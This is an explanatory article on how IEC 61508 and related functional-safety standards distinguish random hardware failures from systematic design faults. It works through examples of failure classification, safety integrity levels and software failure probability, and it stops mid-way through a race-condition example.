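# Random hardware faults and systematic design faults in safety standards

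## Random and systematic failure, and the safety levels built on them

Functional safety engineering deals with equipment that must act correctly to keep a machine or plant from harming people, such as the valve that cuts off fuel to an overheating boiler. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the field's main international standard, IEC 61508, between 1998 and 2000 and revised it in 2010. The standard covers electrical, electronic and programmable electronic systems in most industries, and committees have adapted it for particular sectors, including process plants (IEC 61511) and cars (ISO 26262).

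These standards sort failures into two kinds. Random hardware failures happen when parts wear out or break, and engineers have to show by calculation that they will be rare enough. Systematic failures, which include all software failures, come from mistakes in specification, design, manufacture or use. For these, the standards set requirements on how people do the work but do not set a failure rate.

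A sensor, a logic unit (a small industrial computer) and a valve on the feed line can protect a pressure vessel in a chemical plant. The sensor measures the pressure, and the logic unit closes the valve when the reading exceeds a limit. Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* describes safety systems in general as the same chain of detector, logic solver and actuating item. Closing the valve at high pressure is the chain's safety function, an action that keeps equipment safe when a hazard arises.

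A fault is a defect or abnormal condition in an item that can cause it to fail. A failure is the event in which the item stops doing what is required or does something else. If corrosion on the valve stem keeps the valve open when the pressure climbs, the corrosion is the fault and the valve staying open is the failure. A wrong limit typed into the logic unit is also a fault, though it can have no effect for years, until the pressure enters the range where the limit matters. A valve that sticks open has failed dangerously, while one that slams shut at normal pressure stops production for a day but leaves the vessel safe. The numerical targets below count only dangerous failures.

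### The two definitions

Part 4 of IEC 61508 defines both kinds of failure, and the system-safety researcher Peter Bernard Ladkin (2018) reprints the definitions with their notes in *Systematic and random error in systems*. A random hardware failure is one "occurring at a random time" that results from one or more "possible degradation mechanisms in the hardware". A systematic failure is one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which can be eliminated only by modifying the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or something similar.

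Two of the notes make the second definition easier to apply. Corrective maintenance without modification usually does not remove the cause of a systematic failure, and an engineer can reproduce the failure by simulating its cause. Replacing the corroded valve with a new one of the same model fixes the problem, at least until the new one corrodes, but replacing the logic unit with an identical one running the same program leaves the fault in place. The vessel will overpressure again at the same reading, and anyone can reproduce the failure on a bench by feeding that signal to the unit.

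"Random" has a narrower meaning in IEC 61508 than in statistics. Ladkin explains, "It means that your kit breaks." The IADC Lexicon's entry for *Random Failure* uses a broader definition from ISO/TR 12489, a 2013 technical report on reliability modelling, and a slip by a tired worker can count as a random failure under it. IEC 61508 treats human error in design, installation or operation as a cause of systematic failure, so a failure rate taken from one document may include events that the other excludes.

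A further note to the second definition says that IEC 61508 classes every failure of a safety-related system as either a random hardware failure or a systematic one. Software has no parts to degrade. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains that all software failures are therefore systematic, but that they can still be treated statistically because the inputs that trigger them may arrive at random. Hardware can also fail systematically. If the designer chose a valve too weak to close against full pressure, every copy of it will fail in the same way, even when new. Engineers disagree about which of the two categories some failures belong to.

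### Why only one kind gets a rate

The standard distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures by how predictable they are. Components degrade by many mechanisms at different speeds, and manufacturing tolerances spread the failures out further, so equipment made of many components fails "at predictable rates but at unpredictable (i.e. random) times". For example, records on ten thousand valves allow a fairly good estimate of how many will stick next year, but not of when a particular valve will stick. Systematic failures have no such regularity, according to the standard's notes, because "the events leading to them cannot easily be predicted". For a mistake such as a mistyped pressure limit, there are no comparable records from which to estimate a rate.

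exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures*, from a functional safety consultancy, adds a piece of committee history. By its account the two categories came out of discussions about what to include in the probability calculation, and the members left systematic failures out partly because a change of design or procedure could fix them for good. That is a different argument from unpredictability. It works well for a fault somebody has found, and less well for the ones still hidden in the system on the day it starts up.

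Ron Bell, an engineer at Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), and a past chair of the IEC working group on functional safety, gave a more modest explanation. He wrote that it was difficult and often impossible to put a probability on the failure of complex systems containing software, and that software assurance relied on procedures because no method of doing so was widely accepted. The standard's note describes systematic failures as unpredictable "by their very nature", whereas Bell's explanation describes the state of the art in the 1990s, which could change. Bell's explanation is easier to defend. The wording of IEC 61511 also leaves room for quantification, since it states that systematic safety integrity "cannot usually be quantified", as quoted in Kenexis' *Systematic Safety Integrity*.

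### The safety integrity levels

Safety integrity is the probability that a system will satisfactorily perform its safety functions under stated conditions and within a stated time. IEC 61508 divides it into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the most demanding. The level required of a function depends on how much risk the function has to remove. Suppose the pressure in the vessel would exceed the limit once in ten years, and the plant's owner will tolerate a rupture no more than once in 2,000 years. The shutdown function may then fail on at most one demand in 200, a probability of 5 × 10⁻³, which falls in the SIL 2 band.

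Which of the two scales applies depends on how often a function has to act. A function that has to act once a year or less, like the vessel's shutdown, gets a limit on PFDavg, the average probability that it is unavailable when a demand comes. The limit is on an average because the chance that the valve has stuck undetected grows between tests and drops after each one. A function that acts more often, or continuously, gets a limit on PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

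| SIL | Low demand: PFDavg | High demand or continuous: PFH (per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Each band includes its lower end and excludes its upper end. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains that the lower ends limit the reliability that can be claimed, so nobody may claim better than one failure in 100,000 demands, or one in a billion hours. They do not require a SIL 4 function to fail at least once in 100,000 demands, as a literal reading of the bottom row would suggest. There is no SIL 0, so a function that cannot meet even the top row does not qualify as a safety function under the standard.

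At the higher levels, engineers can't measure the frequencies in the right-hand column by counting failures. A hundred million hours is about 11,400 years, longer than any single system runs, so a SIL 4 "frequency" is calculated from a model rather than taken from operating records.

### One grade, two demands

A SIL sets a standard of workmanship as well as a number. Bell wrote that it specifies the precautions a designer must take against both random hardware failures and systematic ones. The two kinds of precautions work quite differently.

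For the vessel's SIL 2 shutdown, an engineer first adds up the PFDavg of the sensor, the logic unit and the valve, counting only random hardware failures, and the sum has to meet the target. The people who specified, designed, programmed and installed the system then have to show that they used the methods the standard sets out for SIL 2, including the software techniques it lists for that level. A strong result on one requirement does not make up for a weak result on the other.

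On its face, the table limits dangerous failures of the safety function from any cause, but the calculation covers only hardware breakdown. If the calculation for the vessel gives 5 × 10⁻³, the real chance that the vessel goes unprotected is 5 × 10⁻³ plus some contribution from wrong limits, missing requirements and programming errors. Nobody calculates that contribution. The premise is that work done to SIL 2 rigor keeps it small. According to Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, IEC 61508 deliberately leaves out the probabilities of systematic failure for both hardware and software.

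Some evidence suggests that systematic failures, the uncounted part, can outnumber random ones. Bell cites an HSE analysis of 34 incidents involving control systems, which found that 60% of the failures had been "built in" before the system went into use. That probably understates the systematic share, since mistakes in operation, maintenance and later modification are also systematic but fall in the other 40%. But the sample is small, includes only cases where something had already gone wrong, and dates from before IEC 61508 was in force, so it doesn't show how often a system built to the standard fails because of a design mistake.

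### Systematic capability

The plant's engineer buys the sensor from a manufacturer who knows nothing about the vessel. The manufacturer can supply failure rates for random hardware faults. For systematic faults, IEC 61508 uses systematic capability (SC), a grade from SC 1 to SC 4. *Systematic Capability for Elements* (Reeve, 2014), a talk by a functional safety consultant, gives the definition from Part 4, in which SC measures the confidence that an element's defences against systematic failure meet the requirements of the corresponding SIL, for a specified function, when the user applies the element as its safety manual instructs. A sensor with SC 2 is good enough in this respect for a SIL 2 function. No formula turns SC 2 into a failure rate, and Ladkin calls SC a "non-numerical quality".

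Reeve gives a specimen data sheet for a position sensor that covers both random and systematic failure. It lists a rate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour for dangerous failures that the sensor's self-checks miss, a PFDavg of 9.4 × 10⁻³, and SC 2. The sensor meets the systematic requirement for SIL 2, but its PFDavg is barely inside the SIL 2 band, leaving almost nothing for the logic unit and the valve. That PFDavg alone exceeds the vessel's target of 5 × 10⁻³.

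A manufacturer can earn the grade in three ways. Route 1S requires developing the element through the standard's full lifecycle, using the listed techniques and documenting the work as proof. Route 2S relies on a record of reliable use, and Route 3S applies to existing software. Under Route 1S, higher SILs require more rigor. For example, the table for system validation makes project management mandatory at every SIL, but SIL 1 and 2 require only low effectiveness, such as defined responsibilities and trained staff. SIL 4 requires high effectiveness, which includes validation by people independent of the design. An assessor then judges the evidence, and Reeve acknowledges that some of these judgements are qualitative.

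Redundancy affects random and systematic faults differently. Suppose a second sensor is added to a weak one so that either can trigger the shutdown. If the two break independently, the chance that both are out of action at once is around 10⁻⁴, roughly a hundredfold improvement. A second copy does not protect against a design error, because both sensors will misread the same pressure in the same way. Under the standard, a redundant group can therefore be rated at most one grade above its lowest member, and only if a common-cause analysis justifies treating the members as sufficiently independent. Two or more sufficiently independent SC 2 sensors can count as SC 3, but no number of them can count as SC 4. Even one grade may be too much credit for software. Bell reports doubts about building the second channel with a different technology or programming language, since most mistakes are in the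 specification that both channels share.

Kenexis, a consultancy, insists that neither IEC 61508 nor IEC 61511 requires combining systematic capability grades in this way. It may be right about IEC 61511, since by its reading systematic capability appears there only as a definition. But its claim about IEC 61508 is hard to reconcile with the clauses Reeve cites, 7.4.3.2 and 7.4.3.3 of Part 2, at least for anyone who wants the higher grade for a redundant pair.

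Ladkin's more fundamental objection is that the SC grade depends on whether a developer used a technique, not on how or why. Two teams can use the same techniques, produce software of very different quality, and still receive the same SC grade. He does agree that thorough use of good methods justifies more trust in a program than in code bought from a random supplier without oversight.

### Where the split came from

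During the 1980s, plant operators increasingly handed safety functions to computers, which were cheaper over their lifetime and could do more than the relays and hardwired circuits they replaced. The early results were often poor. Bell lists badly planned projects, inadequate safety requirements, weak software validation, and documents that did not match what was in the plant, all of which are systematic problems rather than random hardware failures.

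The computers also made the old way of judging safety inadequate. Engineers could predict the performance of a simple hardwired circuit with some confidence, but a programmable unit doing the same job was far more complex. Its failure modes were not always predictable, and testing was still necessary but no longer sufficient. HSE wrote guidelines, Germany produced a draft standard in 1990, and the IEC began work on an international one, numbered 1508. *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* (Brazendale, 1995) describes a draft that already treated random hardware faults and systematic faults separately.

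According to Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, the prevailing approach before IEC 61508 was to find and fix everything that could go dangerously wrong, and the standard also introduced quantifying risk and reducing it to an acceptable level. In a sense the standard kept both approaches, using the new one for random hardware failures and something close to the old one for systematic faults.

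### Aircraft and cars

Avionics is outside the scope of IEC 61508, but aviation makes much the same distinction between random and systematic failures. Regulators set a probability target per flight hour for each failure condition, on the order of 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one, and manufacturers calculate whether random hardware failures stay within it. Software and complex chips are assigned a design assurance level (DAL) from A, the strictest, to E. The level determines how rigorous the development process must be but does not specify a failure rate.

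Carmakers use the automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) of ISO 26262, which run from A to D, with D the strictest. Rajaram (2020), writing for the chipmaker Texas Instruments, describes the same division for semiconductors, in which rigorous development processes address systematic failures and random hardware failures have to meet quantitative metrics. Those metrics exclude systematic failures, so a chip's calculated failure rate doesn't account for mistakes in its design.

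## Deciding which kind a given failure is

An engineer who finds a failed part has to decide whether it belongs in the failure rate. If the failure was random, it counts. If it was systematic, it goes to somebody who can change the design or the procedure, and the rate ignores it. The definitions in IEC 61508 come down to three questions:

1. Did something physically degrade?
2. Would a change of design or procedure stop the failure recurring?
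3. Would identical copies fail under the same conditions?

The answers are yes, no and no for a textbook random failure, and no, yes and yes for the mistyped pressure limit. Many real failures give other combinations.

### Five cases

| Failure | Did something degrade? | Would a change stop it? | Would copies fail alike? | Usual label under IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay worn by switching | Yes | No, only delay it | No, they wear out at different times | Random |
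| Capacitor rated below its working voltage | Yes | Yes | Yes, but at different times | Systematic |
| Sensor from a bad production batch | Yes | Yes, at the factory | Only those from the batch | Systematic, but disputed |
| Memory bit flipped by radiation | No | No, only make it rarer | No | Random, though the definition fits badly |
| Valve left closed after maintenance | No | Perhaps | Rarely | Systematic, but disputed |

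A worn-out relay can be hard to classify. Its contacts burn a little every time they switch, and no two relays burn through on the same day, which makes the failure look random. But suppose the manufacturer rated the relay for 100,000 operations and the plant has run it for 300,000. *Are All Random Failures Systematic?*, a blog post from Analog Devices, classes the choice of parts that wear out within their intended use as a systematic failure. On that view, the worn contact is a planning mistake. Hendrik Schäbe, a reliability specialist, points out that most calculations assume a constant failure rate, which holds only if somebody replaces parts before they age. In *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure* (2025), he found that several of the main rail, car and aviation standards do not deal with ageing at all.

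Analog Devices lists a 3-volt capacitor used where a 5-volt one is needed as a systematic fault, and the right part would fix it. But the capacitor still breaks down by a physical process, sooner in some units than in others. Schäbe describes the same pattern in mechanical parts that are too weak for their load and fail from fatigue. The design error allows a random failure mechanism that a stronger part would have prevented. He distinguishes this from a design error that involves no ageing, such as a device that fails as soon as it reaches a temperature its specification allows. IEC 61508 calls both kinds of error systematic, but anyone with good records can estimate the failure rate of a thousand undersized capacitors.

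Whether a bad batch counts as a systematic failure depends on what counts as a copy. If one month's sensors left the factory with weak solder joints, other sensors from that month will probably crack too, while the same model from other months will not. The definition in IEC 61508 explicitly mentions the manufacturing process, so the failure is systematic. William Goble of exida disagrees. He says a realistic failure rate has to include material defects and random failures in the manufacturing process, because no factory has yet stopped producing defects. The systematic label fits fairly well when the maker can recall a single bad batch, but not when a factory steadily produces a few defective units. The same difficulty arises with defective processors.

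A bit flip fits neither definition. A particle strikes a memory cell and changes a 0 to a 1, but the cell works perfectly once the computer rewrites it. Olwen Morgan, replying to Ladkin on a system-safety mailing list in 2018, objected that such an event is physically random but hardly degradation. Since IEC 61508 puts every failure in one of two classes, a strict reader would have to call the flip systematic, which makes no sense for an event that affects one copy of the hardware and not another. Engineers treat it as random and give it a rate. This is sensible because the strikes occur at a fairly steady average rate, but it classifies the failures by how they behave and ignores the word "degradation" in the definition of a random failure.

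In the last case, a technician testing the vessel's pressure sensor closes a small isolating valve between the sensor and the vessel, then forgets to reopen it. Nothing has broken, but the sensor can no longer measure the vessel's pressure. The failure is systematic under IEC 61508 and also under the PDS method, which the Norwegian oil industry uses to predict the reliability of safety systems. *Failures and Failure Classification*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, reproduces the PDS scheme, which classifies both a valve in the wrong position and a badly calibrated sensor as systematic failures. It also reproduces the scheme from ISO/TR 12489, which counts slips in routine work as random but poor training and faulty procedures as systematic.

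Steve Gandy of exida considers a well-trained technician who makes a mistake in a calibration they have done many times, although the procedure and paperwork are correct. He calls the failure random, but under PDS it is systematic. He concedes that requiring a second person to check the work, a systematic improvement, would help prevent the error. So whether a change would prevent a failure can seem to have a different answer depending on whether anyone has thought of the change yet.

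Morgan also asked how anyone could eliminate a systematic failure by documenting it. In a different version of the valve case, the written test procedure leaves out the step of reopening the valve. Every technician who follows it will leave the valve closed, and correcting the document removes the cause.

### Competing definitions

Some of this disagreement comes from the standards themselves. IEC 61508 defines a systematic failure as one related "in a deterministic way" to its cause. The second edition of IEC 61511 drops that phrase and describes a failure "related to a pre-existing fault, which consistently occurs under particular conditions". Under both definitions, only a modification can eliminate the failure.

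The International Electrotechnical Vocabulary, which the IEC publishes online as Electropedia, defines *systematic failure* twice. The 2014 entry repeats the wording of IEC 61508. The 2015 entry defines it as a "failure that consistently occurs under particular conditions of handling, storage or use" and does not require that only a modification can cure it. Ladkin blames the mismatch partly on the committees behind the two entries, which had almost no members in common.

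Under the 2015 wording, only the question about identical copies still matters. It needs care because, according to a note in the entry, not all reproducible failures are systematic. The entry gives no example, but one would be contact failure in a relay that a laboratory switches on and off until it fails.

The documents also differ on whether the fault or the failure comes first. In IEC 61511, the fault exists before the failure. According to Electropedia's *systematic fault* (2015), a systematic fault often results from a systematic failure, because "fault" there means the state of an item that cannot do its job. Anyone who merges failure records from companies that follow different documents needs to check which sense of "fault" each company used.

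### The complaint about IEC 61511

In *IEC 61511 is Wrong About Systematic Failures*, Stephen Thomas, a member of the committees for both standards, argues that the change of wording was harmful because it turned a narrow category into a very broad one. Human errors and many design errors recur irregularly, at rates a plant could measure. IEC 61511 nevertheless classifies them as systematic and advises leaving them out of the calculation. Of the seven design errors Thomas lists as examples, only two make the safety function fail every time, one of them an actuator too small to close its valve under pressure. The other five, including poor freeze protection and unexpected vibration, only make failures more frequent.

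Thomas's reading of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 is not fully convincing. IEC 61508 already lists human error in operation as a cause of systematic failure, so IEC 61511 did not introduce it. Thomas himself says that human errors are often not pre-existing faults, and if so, the newer wording in IEC 61511, taken literally, would exclude them from systematic failure.

Thomas's argument about the consequences is stronger. IEC 61511 says it is very difficult to estimate systematic failures from field experience, yet it also asks plants to use field experience as evidence that dangerous systematic faults are rare enough. It requires calculations to include common-cause failures, in which one shared cause disables several redundant items, and Thomas says most of those are systematic. The International Society of Automation published methods for quantifying systematic failures in 2002. Thomas thinks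 "difficult to quantify" slowly came to mean "don't need to be quantified".

Kenexis, which defends IEC 61511 on this point, warns that putting human failures into the calculation leads to misguided remedies, such as more redundancy or more testing. For example, suppose one test in 1,000 ends with the isolating valve left closed, and the next test always finds it. The shutdown is then out of action for a thousandth of the time, whether the tests are yearly or monthly, because every test is another chance to leave the valve closed. An analyst who entered the same events as random breakdowns would expect monthly testing to cut that time to a twelfth of what it is with yearly testing.

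Kenexis is right that the usual formula leads to bad recommendations here, but a different formula could use the one-in-1,000 figure.

*The Updated PDS Method With a Focus on Systematic Failures* explains that the PDS method quantifies systematic failures as well as random ones in order to predict how equipment will actually perform in the field. In the method's handbook, *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2010) warn that uncritical calculation can produce very good but "highly unrealistic figures". The companion data handbook, *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), lists a "random hardware fraction" alongside the failure rates, so readers can see how much of the total rate the analysts attribute to random hardware failure.

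### What the sorting does to a failure rate

To test how consistently people apply the definitions, exida asked 54 people to classify 16 example failures as random, systematic or end-of-life. No example received a unanimous answer. The disagreement may still be small, because a single dissenter prevents unanimity and exida does not report how many people chose each answer.

The field data are more worrying because some failure rates for the same type of product differ by a factor of 100. Goble reported this in another exida article after studying hundreds of sets of failure records, and said that one significant reason was what the analysts counted as random. He had heard both a speaker from a German certification body and a valve manufacturer say that most mechanical failures are systematic. On this view, a valve fails because the customer chose the wrong model or the designer made it too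 weak, and analysts leave both kinds of failure out of the random failure rate.

Suppose a company records 20 dangerous failures of one valve model in 10⁷ hours of operation, roughly what 1,000 valves accumulate in 14 months. The failure rate is

20 / 10⁷ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

An analyst then decides that 12 of the failures were systematic and strikes them out, which leaves

8 / 10⁷ = 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

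The claimed rate has fallen by 60%, and nobody has touched a valve. (A count of 20 also carries a fair amount of statistical uncertainty, but that is a separate problem.)

This could decide whether the pressure vessel's shutdown passes. If the plant tests the valve once a year, a stuck valve goes unnoticed for an average of about six months, or 4,380 hours. At the full rate, the probability that the valve is unavailable is about 8.8 × 10⁻³, well over the target of 5 × 10⁻³ for the entire shutdown function. The reduced rate, which results from 12 decisions about how to label failures, lowers that probability to about 3.5 × 10⁻³. This leaves some room for the sensor and the logic unit, so the design passes.

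exida proposes counting every failure and also reviewing each one to see whether somebody can prevent the next. If the company fixes the cause of the 12 failures and only eight or nine occur in the next 10⁷ hours, it can claim the lower rate. If 18 occur, the fix did not work. Gandy similarly proposes treating every field failure as random "until proven otherwise". Analog Devices doubts that this is the cautious choice, since a systematic fault threatens every copy of a product at once. exida's proposal answers this objection because it requires a search for the cause even when a failure is counted as random.

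If every failure is counted, the analyst still has to decide whether it belongs in the product's failure rate or the site's. exida's *Site Specific vs. Product Specific* describes a plant where a maintenance worker tested direct-current input modules by connecting them to a 115-volt mains plug, and every module failed. exida argues that a product's failure rate should leave such events out, because one site's bad practice should not raise the rate used for a well-run site, and that analysts should model site failures separately. This is consistent with counting every failure only if the site's own calculation includes those left out of the product's rate. Lundteigen and Rausand note that manufacturers mainly report random hardware failures, while users see random and systematic ones mixed together, and that the rates in operation are often higher than the manufacturers suggest. According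 to Thomas, the rates on certificates and those in user data frequently differ by a factor of ten.

### Is every failure systematic?

Goble's magazine column *All failures are systematic* describes a debate over random and systematic failures that had already gone on for many years. Analog Devices works through the argument that every failure is systematic, using a computer chip as the example. If the chip fails early, the factory should have screened out weak units. If it wears out, the designer chose the wrong part for the job. If it fails in the middle of its life, engineers who open it up may find that a wider metal track or a thicker connection would have prevented the failure, so this failure also traces back to a design decision.

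Whether a failure is classed as random or systematic depends largely on where the investigation stops. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, describes a root cause as the result of an iterative search for the most basic cause of a failure. An investigator who keeps asking why will usually reach a human decision, and the failure then looks systematic.

But this argument confuses reducing failures with eliminating them. Correcting the mistyped pressure limit eliminates failures from that cause. A wider track still degrades, only more slowly, so a population of improved chips has a lower failure rate, but not a rate of zero. IEC 61508 refers to eliminating the failure, and if that is read strictly, many chip failures remain random. The same reading makes the forgotten valve random as well, since a second person checking the work will also forget sometimes. This test therefore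 can't be used to classify ageing as random while excluding human slips from that category.

exida has also promoted the opposite slogan. Stewart (2016), in *All Systematic Failures are Random*, argues that field records should count every real failure until new records show that a change has worked. Schäbe supplies a reason for taking the slogan seriously. A systematic failure is deterministic only in that someone can point to one definite cause, and what triggers it usually comes from the environment at a random time.

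If both slogans can be defended, the distinction between random and systematic failures is probably not a natural one. Goble's recollection of a 1989 standards committee meeting suggests that its members shared this view. An experienced member told him that the standard would set out procedures to reduce systematic failures, that everyone knew even rigorous procedures would miss some, and that the failures left over were "called random failures". On this account, the category depends on what good practice can prevent, so a random failure can be reclassified as systematic when somebody finds a way to prevent it.

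Thomas asks whether the distinction makes any difference. He imagines a device rated for 150°F in a place that is normally about 100°F. One day the temperature reaches 145°F and the device fails. The device was within its rating, so the failure looks random, but a careful specification would have allowed more margin, so the failure also looks systematic. He would rather ask whether anyone can feasibly remove the fault and how to keep the same problem from appearing elsewhere.

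Those questions are better for a plant reviewing its own failures, but the distinction still matters to someone who wants to use a failure rate measured in one place to predict failures in another. Schäbe gives an example from railway equipment. A laboratory can measure a device's failure rate correctly, but if the device cannot withstand the high voltage of the traction system and nobody has separated it from that voltage, it will fail as soon as the voltage reaches it, and the measured rate will be useless. Preventing such design mistakes is part of what makes it reasonable to use the rate.

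## Whether software fails at random

The three sorting questions have clear answers for software. Nothing in a program degrades, changing the code can permanently remove a failure, and identical copies given the same input fail in the same way. Some engineers conclude that a program cannot have a failure probability, because it either contains a mistake and fails whenever circumstances trigger it, or contains none and never fails. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, remark that mechanical engineers who ask for the reliability of software are seldom satisfied with the answer that it is either 1 or 0.

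Those who disagree usually accept all of this about the program but reply that its inputs are uncertain. Peter Ladkin and Bev Littlewood, a specialist in the statistics of software failure, made this point in a 2016 paper that Daniels and Tudor quote. A program that fails in certain circumstances will always fail when exactly those circumstances return, but nobody knows when they will. Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini had already treated software reliability as a matter of probability in 1993, though they doubted that anyone could confirm the highest levels of reliability before the software had been in use for a long time.

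Suppose the vessel's valve should close at 10 bar, but somebody programmed it to close at 12. Every time the pressure peaks between 10 and 12 bar, the program leaves the valve open. The timing of these peaks depends on the pumps, the operators and the weather. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains that if the inputs reach the program through a random process, the failures on those inputs also form a random process. IEC 61508 still labels these failures systematic, but that label doesn't determine whether they have a probability.

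### One program, two probabilities

The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs a system meets in use. Let p(x) be the probability that the next demand brings input x, and let F be the set of inputs that get a wrong response. The probability of failure on a randomly chosen demand is then

pfd = Σ p(x), summed over every x in F.

The program determines F, and the place where it runs determines p(x).

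Suppose the shutdown program contains two mistakes. A sign error in the temperature correction keeps the valve open when the pressure rises fast in freezing weather, and a reading at the top of the sensor's range overflows the variable that stores it. One company installs the program at plant A, which has a mild climate, and at plant B, which has a cold climate and rougher operation.

| Type of demand | Response | Probability at plant A | Probability at plant B |
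|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rise, above freezing | Right | 0.9000 | 0.50 |
| Slow rise, below freezing | Right | 0.0800 | 0.38 |
| Fast rise, above freezing | Right | 0.0180 | 0.07 |
| Fast rise, below freezing | Wrong | 0.0015 | 0.04 |
| Reading at top of range | Wrong | 0.0005 | 0.01 |

At plant A the probability of failure on demand is 0.0015 + 0.0005 = 0.002, or one failure in 500 demands. At plant B it is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, or one in 20. The two plants run identical code, but the program is 25 times more likely to fail on a given demand at plant B.

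A good record at plant A therefore doesn't carry over to plant B. Daniels and Tudor cite the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, when a seemingly small change in operational profile from Ariane 4 had catastrophic results. A number in the navigation software overflowed during a conversion.

*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that this pfd cannot strictly be compared with the PFDavg of the hardware, which would rule out adding the two. PFDavg measures unavailability, and a program that responds wrongly was still available, so its PFDavg is zero however high its pfd, provided it has time to restart between demands. This reasoning takes "unavailability" very literally. A note in IEC 61508 also counts failures that the demand itself causes, and a wrong response to a demand closely resembles one of those. The owner of the vessel still needs to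 know both numbers, because either kind of failure leaves the valve open.

### Failure regions

The inputs that trigger one fault often lie close together. Each demand can be plotted as a point on a map, with the outside temperature on one axis and the speed of the pressure rise on the other. The sign error affects the corner where the temperature is below freezing and the pressure is rising fast, and that corner is the fault's failure region. Plotting the overflow requires a third axis, for the pressure reading, and its failure region is a thin slice at the far end of that axis. The pfd is the probability that a demand lands in any of the failure regions.

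The size of a region on the map is a poor guide to the pfd. A fault could affect half the map and do no harm if the plant never operates there, while a fault at a single point could be serious if the plant passes through that point every day. Many regions are thin because programmers often make mistakes at limits, such as writing "greater than" where they needed "greater than or equal to". Daniels and Tudor say this is why testing at boundary values works so well.

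Temperatures and pressures change gradually. If a program reads them ten times a second and the plant drifts into a failure region, the next few readings will probably fall in that region too, so one fault causes a burst of failures. Anyone who counts each reading as a separate trial will misjudge how much evidence they have.

### Counting by demands and by hours

For a function that acts only on demand, the simplest model is a Bernoulli process, in which every demand is a trial that ends in success or failure. The model needs the pfd to be the same on every demand and the outcome of one demand to have no effect on the next. The probability of n demands without a failure is then (1 − pfd)ⁿ. Over 20 demands that comes to 0.96 at plant A and 0.36 at plant B, so even plant B has a better than one-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong. (How many demands an assessor needs before claiming a particular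 pfd is a later question.)

One way to make the assumptions reasonable is to space demands so far apart that the software restarts between them. Then nothing the program stored during one demand can affect the next.

Software that runs continuously, such as a controller that adjusts a burner's fuel all day, has no separate demands to count. The corresponding model is a Poisson process, in which failures occur at a constant average rate λ per hour, regardless of what has happened before. The probability of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). With λ = 10⁻⁴ per hour, the probability of running for a year (8,760 hours) without a failure is about 42%. λ is the same quantity as PFH in IEC 61508, so the problem of comparing pfd with PFDavg does not arise here.

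Converting a pfd into a failure rate over time requires knowing how often demands occur. At the vessel's rate of one demand in ten years, a program with a pfd of 0.05 would leave the valve open about once in 200 years, and one with a pfd of 0.002 about once in 5,000 years.

Field records can show whether a constant failure rate is plausible. Alonso, Grottke and colleagues (2012), in *The nature of the times to flight software failure during space missions*, tested the times to failure on eight missions for signs that reliability was growing or declining. They fitted probability distributions only to the sequences that showed no trend.

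### Objections to a constant failure probability

Daniels and Tudor accept that an execution either succeeds or fails, but they deny that the probability of failure is usually the same each time. In one of their examples, a program adds one to a 16-bit counter whenever it runs. The first 65,535 runs succeed. On the next run, the counter wraps round to zero and the program gives a wrong output. An observer who had watched those successes would have been very confident that this run would succeed too.

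Another example is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours before failing on the next leap day. Running more copies doesn't help either, because a million copies running for one hour each provide a million hours of experience but no evidence about the second hour.

An assessor can deal with the counter by treating everything the program remembers as part of its input. This is correct in principle but rarely practical, because the operational profile then has to include a probability for every possible state of the memory. The leap-year fault is a worse problem because every copy fails on the same date, so an average hourly failure rate would be too low for that day and too high for every other day.

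But these examples show only that some programs have failure probabilities that change over time, not that a program's reliability has to be 1 or 0. Daniels and Tudor concede that a constant probability might be justified for a simple software interlock that stores nothing between uses, and the vessel's shutdown is close to that. The objection is much stronger for a large program that has accumulated years of data.

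Singpurwalla (1995) argued in *The failure rate of software* that it generally makes no mathematical sense to talk about the failure rate of a piece of software. Where it does make sense, he considered the rate personal, existing only in the engineer's mind.

The example of the two plants partly supports this view. Anyone can look up how often plant B has freezing weather. Which rows of the table get a wrong response is also a fact, but the engineer doesn't know it, or they would have fixed the program. Any pfd that an engineer states before the faults are found therefore depends both on how often conditions such as freezing weather occur and on what that engineer knows about the program. A colleague who has read the code more carefully may reasonably state a different pfd. The estimate is personal in this sense, but the number of failures at plant B doesn't depend on who makes it, so a bad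 estimate will eventually disagree with the records.

### Failures that vanish on retry

The mistakes at plants A and B cause the same failure every time the same conditions return, but programmers also meet failures that they cannot reproduce. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) used two names for software faults, and both have stuck. A Bohrbug is solid, like Niels Bohr's model of the atom, and causes the same failure whenever somebody repeats the conditions. A Heisenbug, named after Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, goes away when somebody looks for it, because the search can disturb the program enough to hide the bug.

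A common source of Heisenbugs is the race condition, in which the result depends on which of two tasks gets to some shared data first. Suppose the vessel has three pressure sensors and the logic unit closes the valve when two of them have read high. A separate task watches each sensor and adds one to a shared count when its reading first crosses the limit. The count starts at 0, and sensors 1 and 2 cross the limit almost together:

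1. Task 1 reads the count and gets 0.
2. Before task 1 can write anything back, a clock interrupt suspends it and task 2 runs.
3. Task 2 reads 0, adds one and writes 1.
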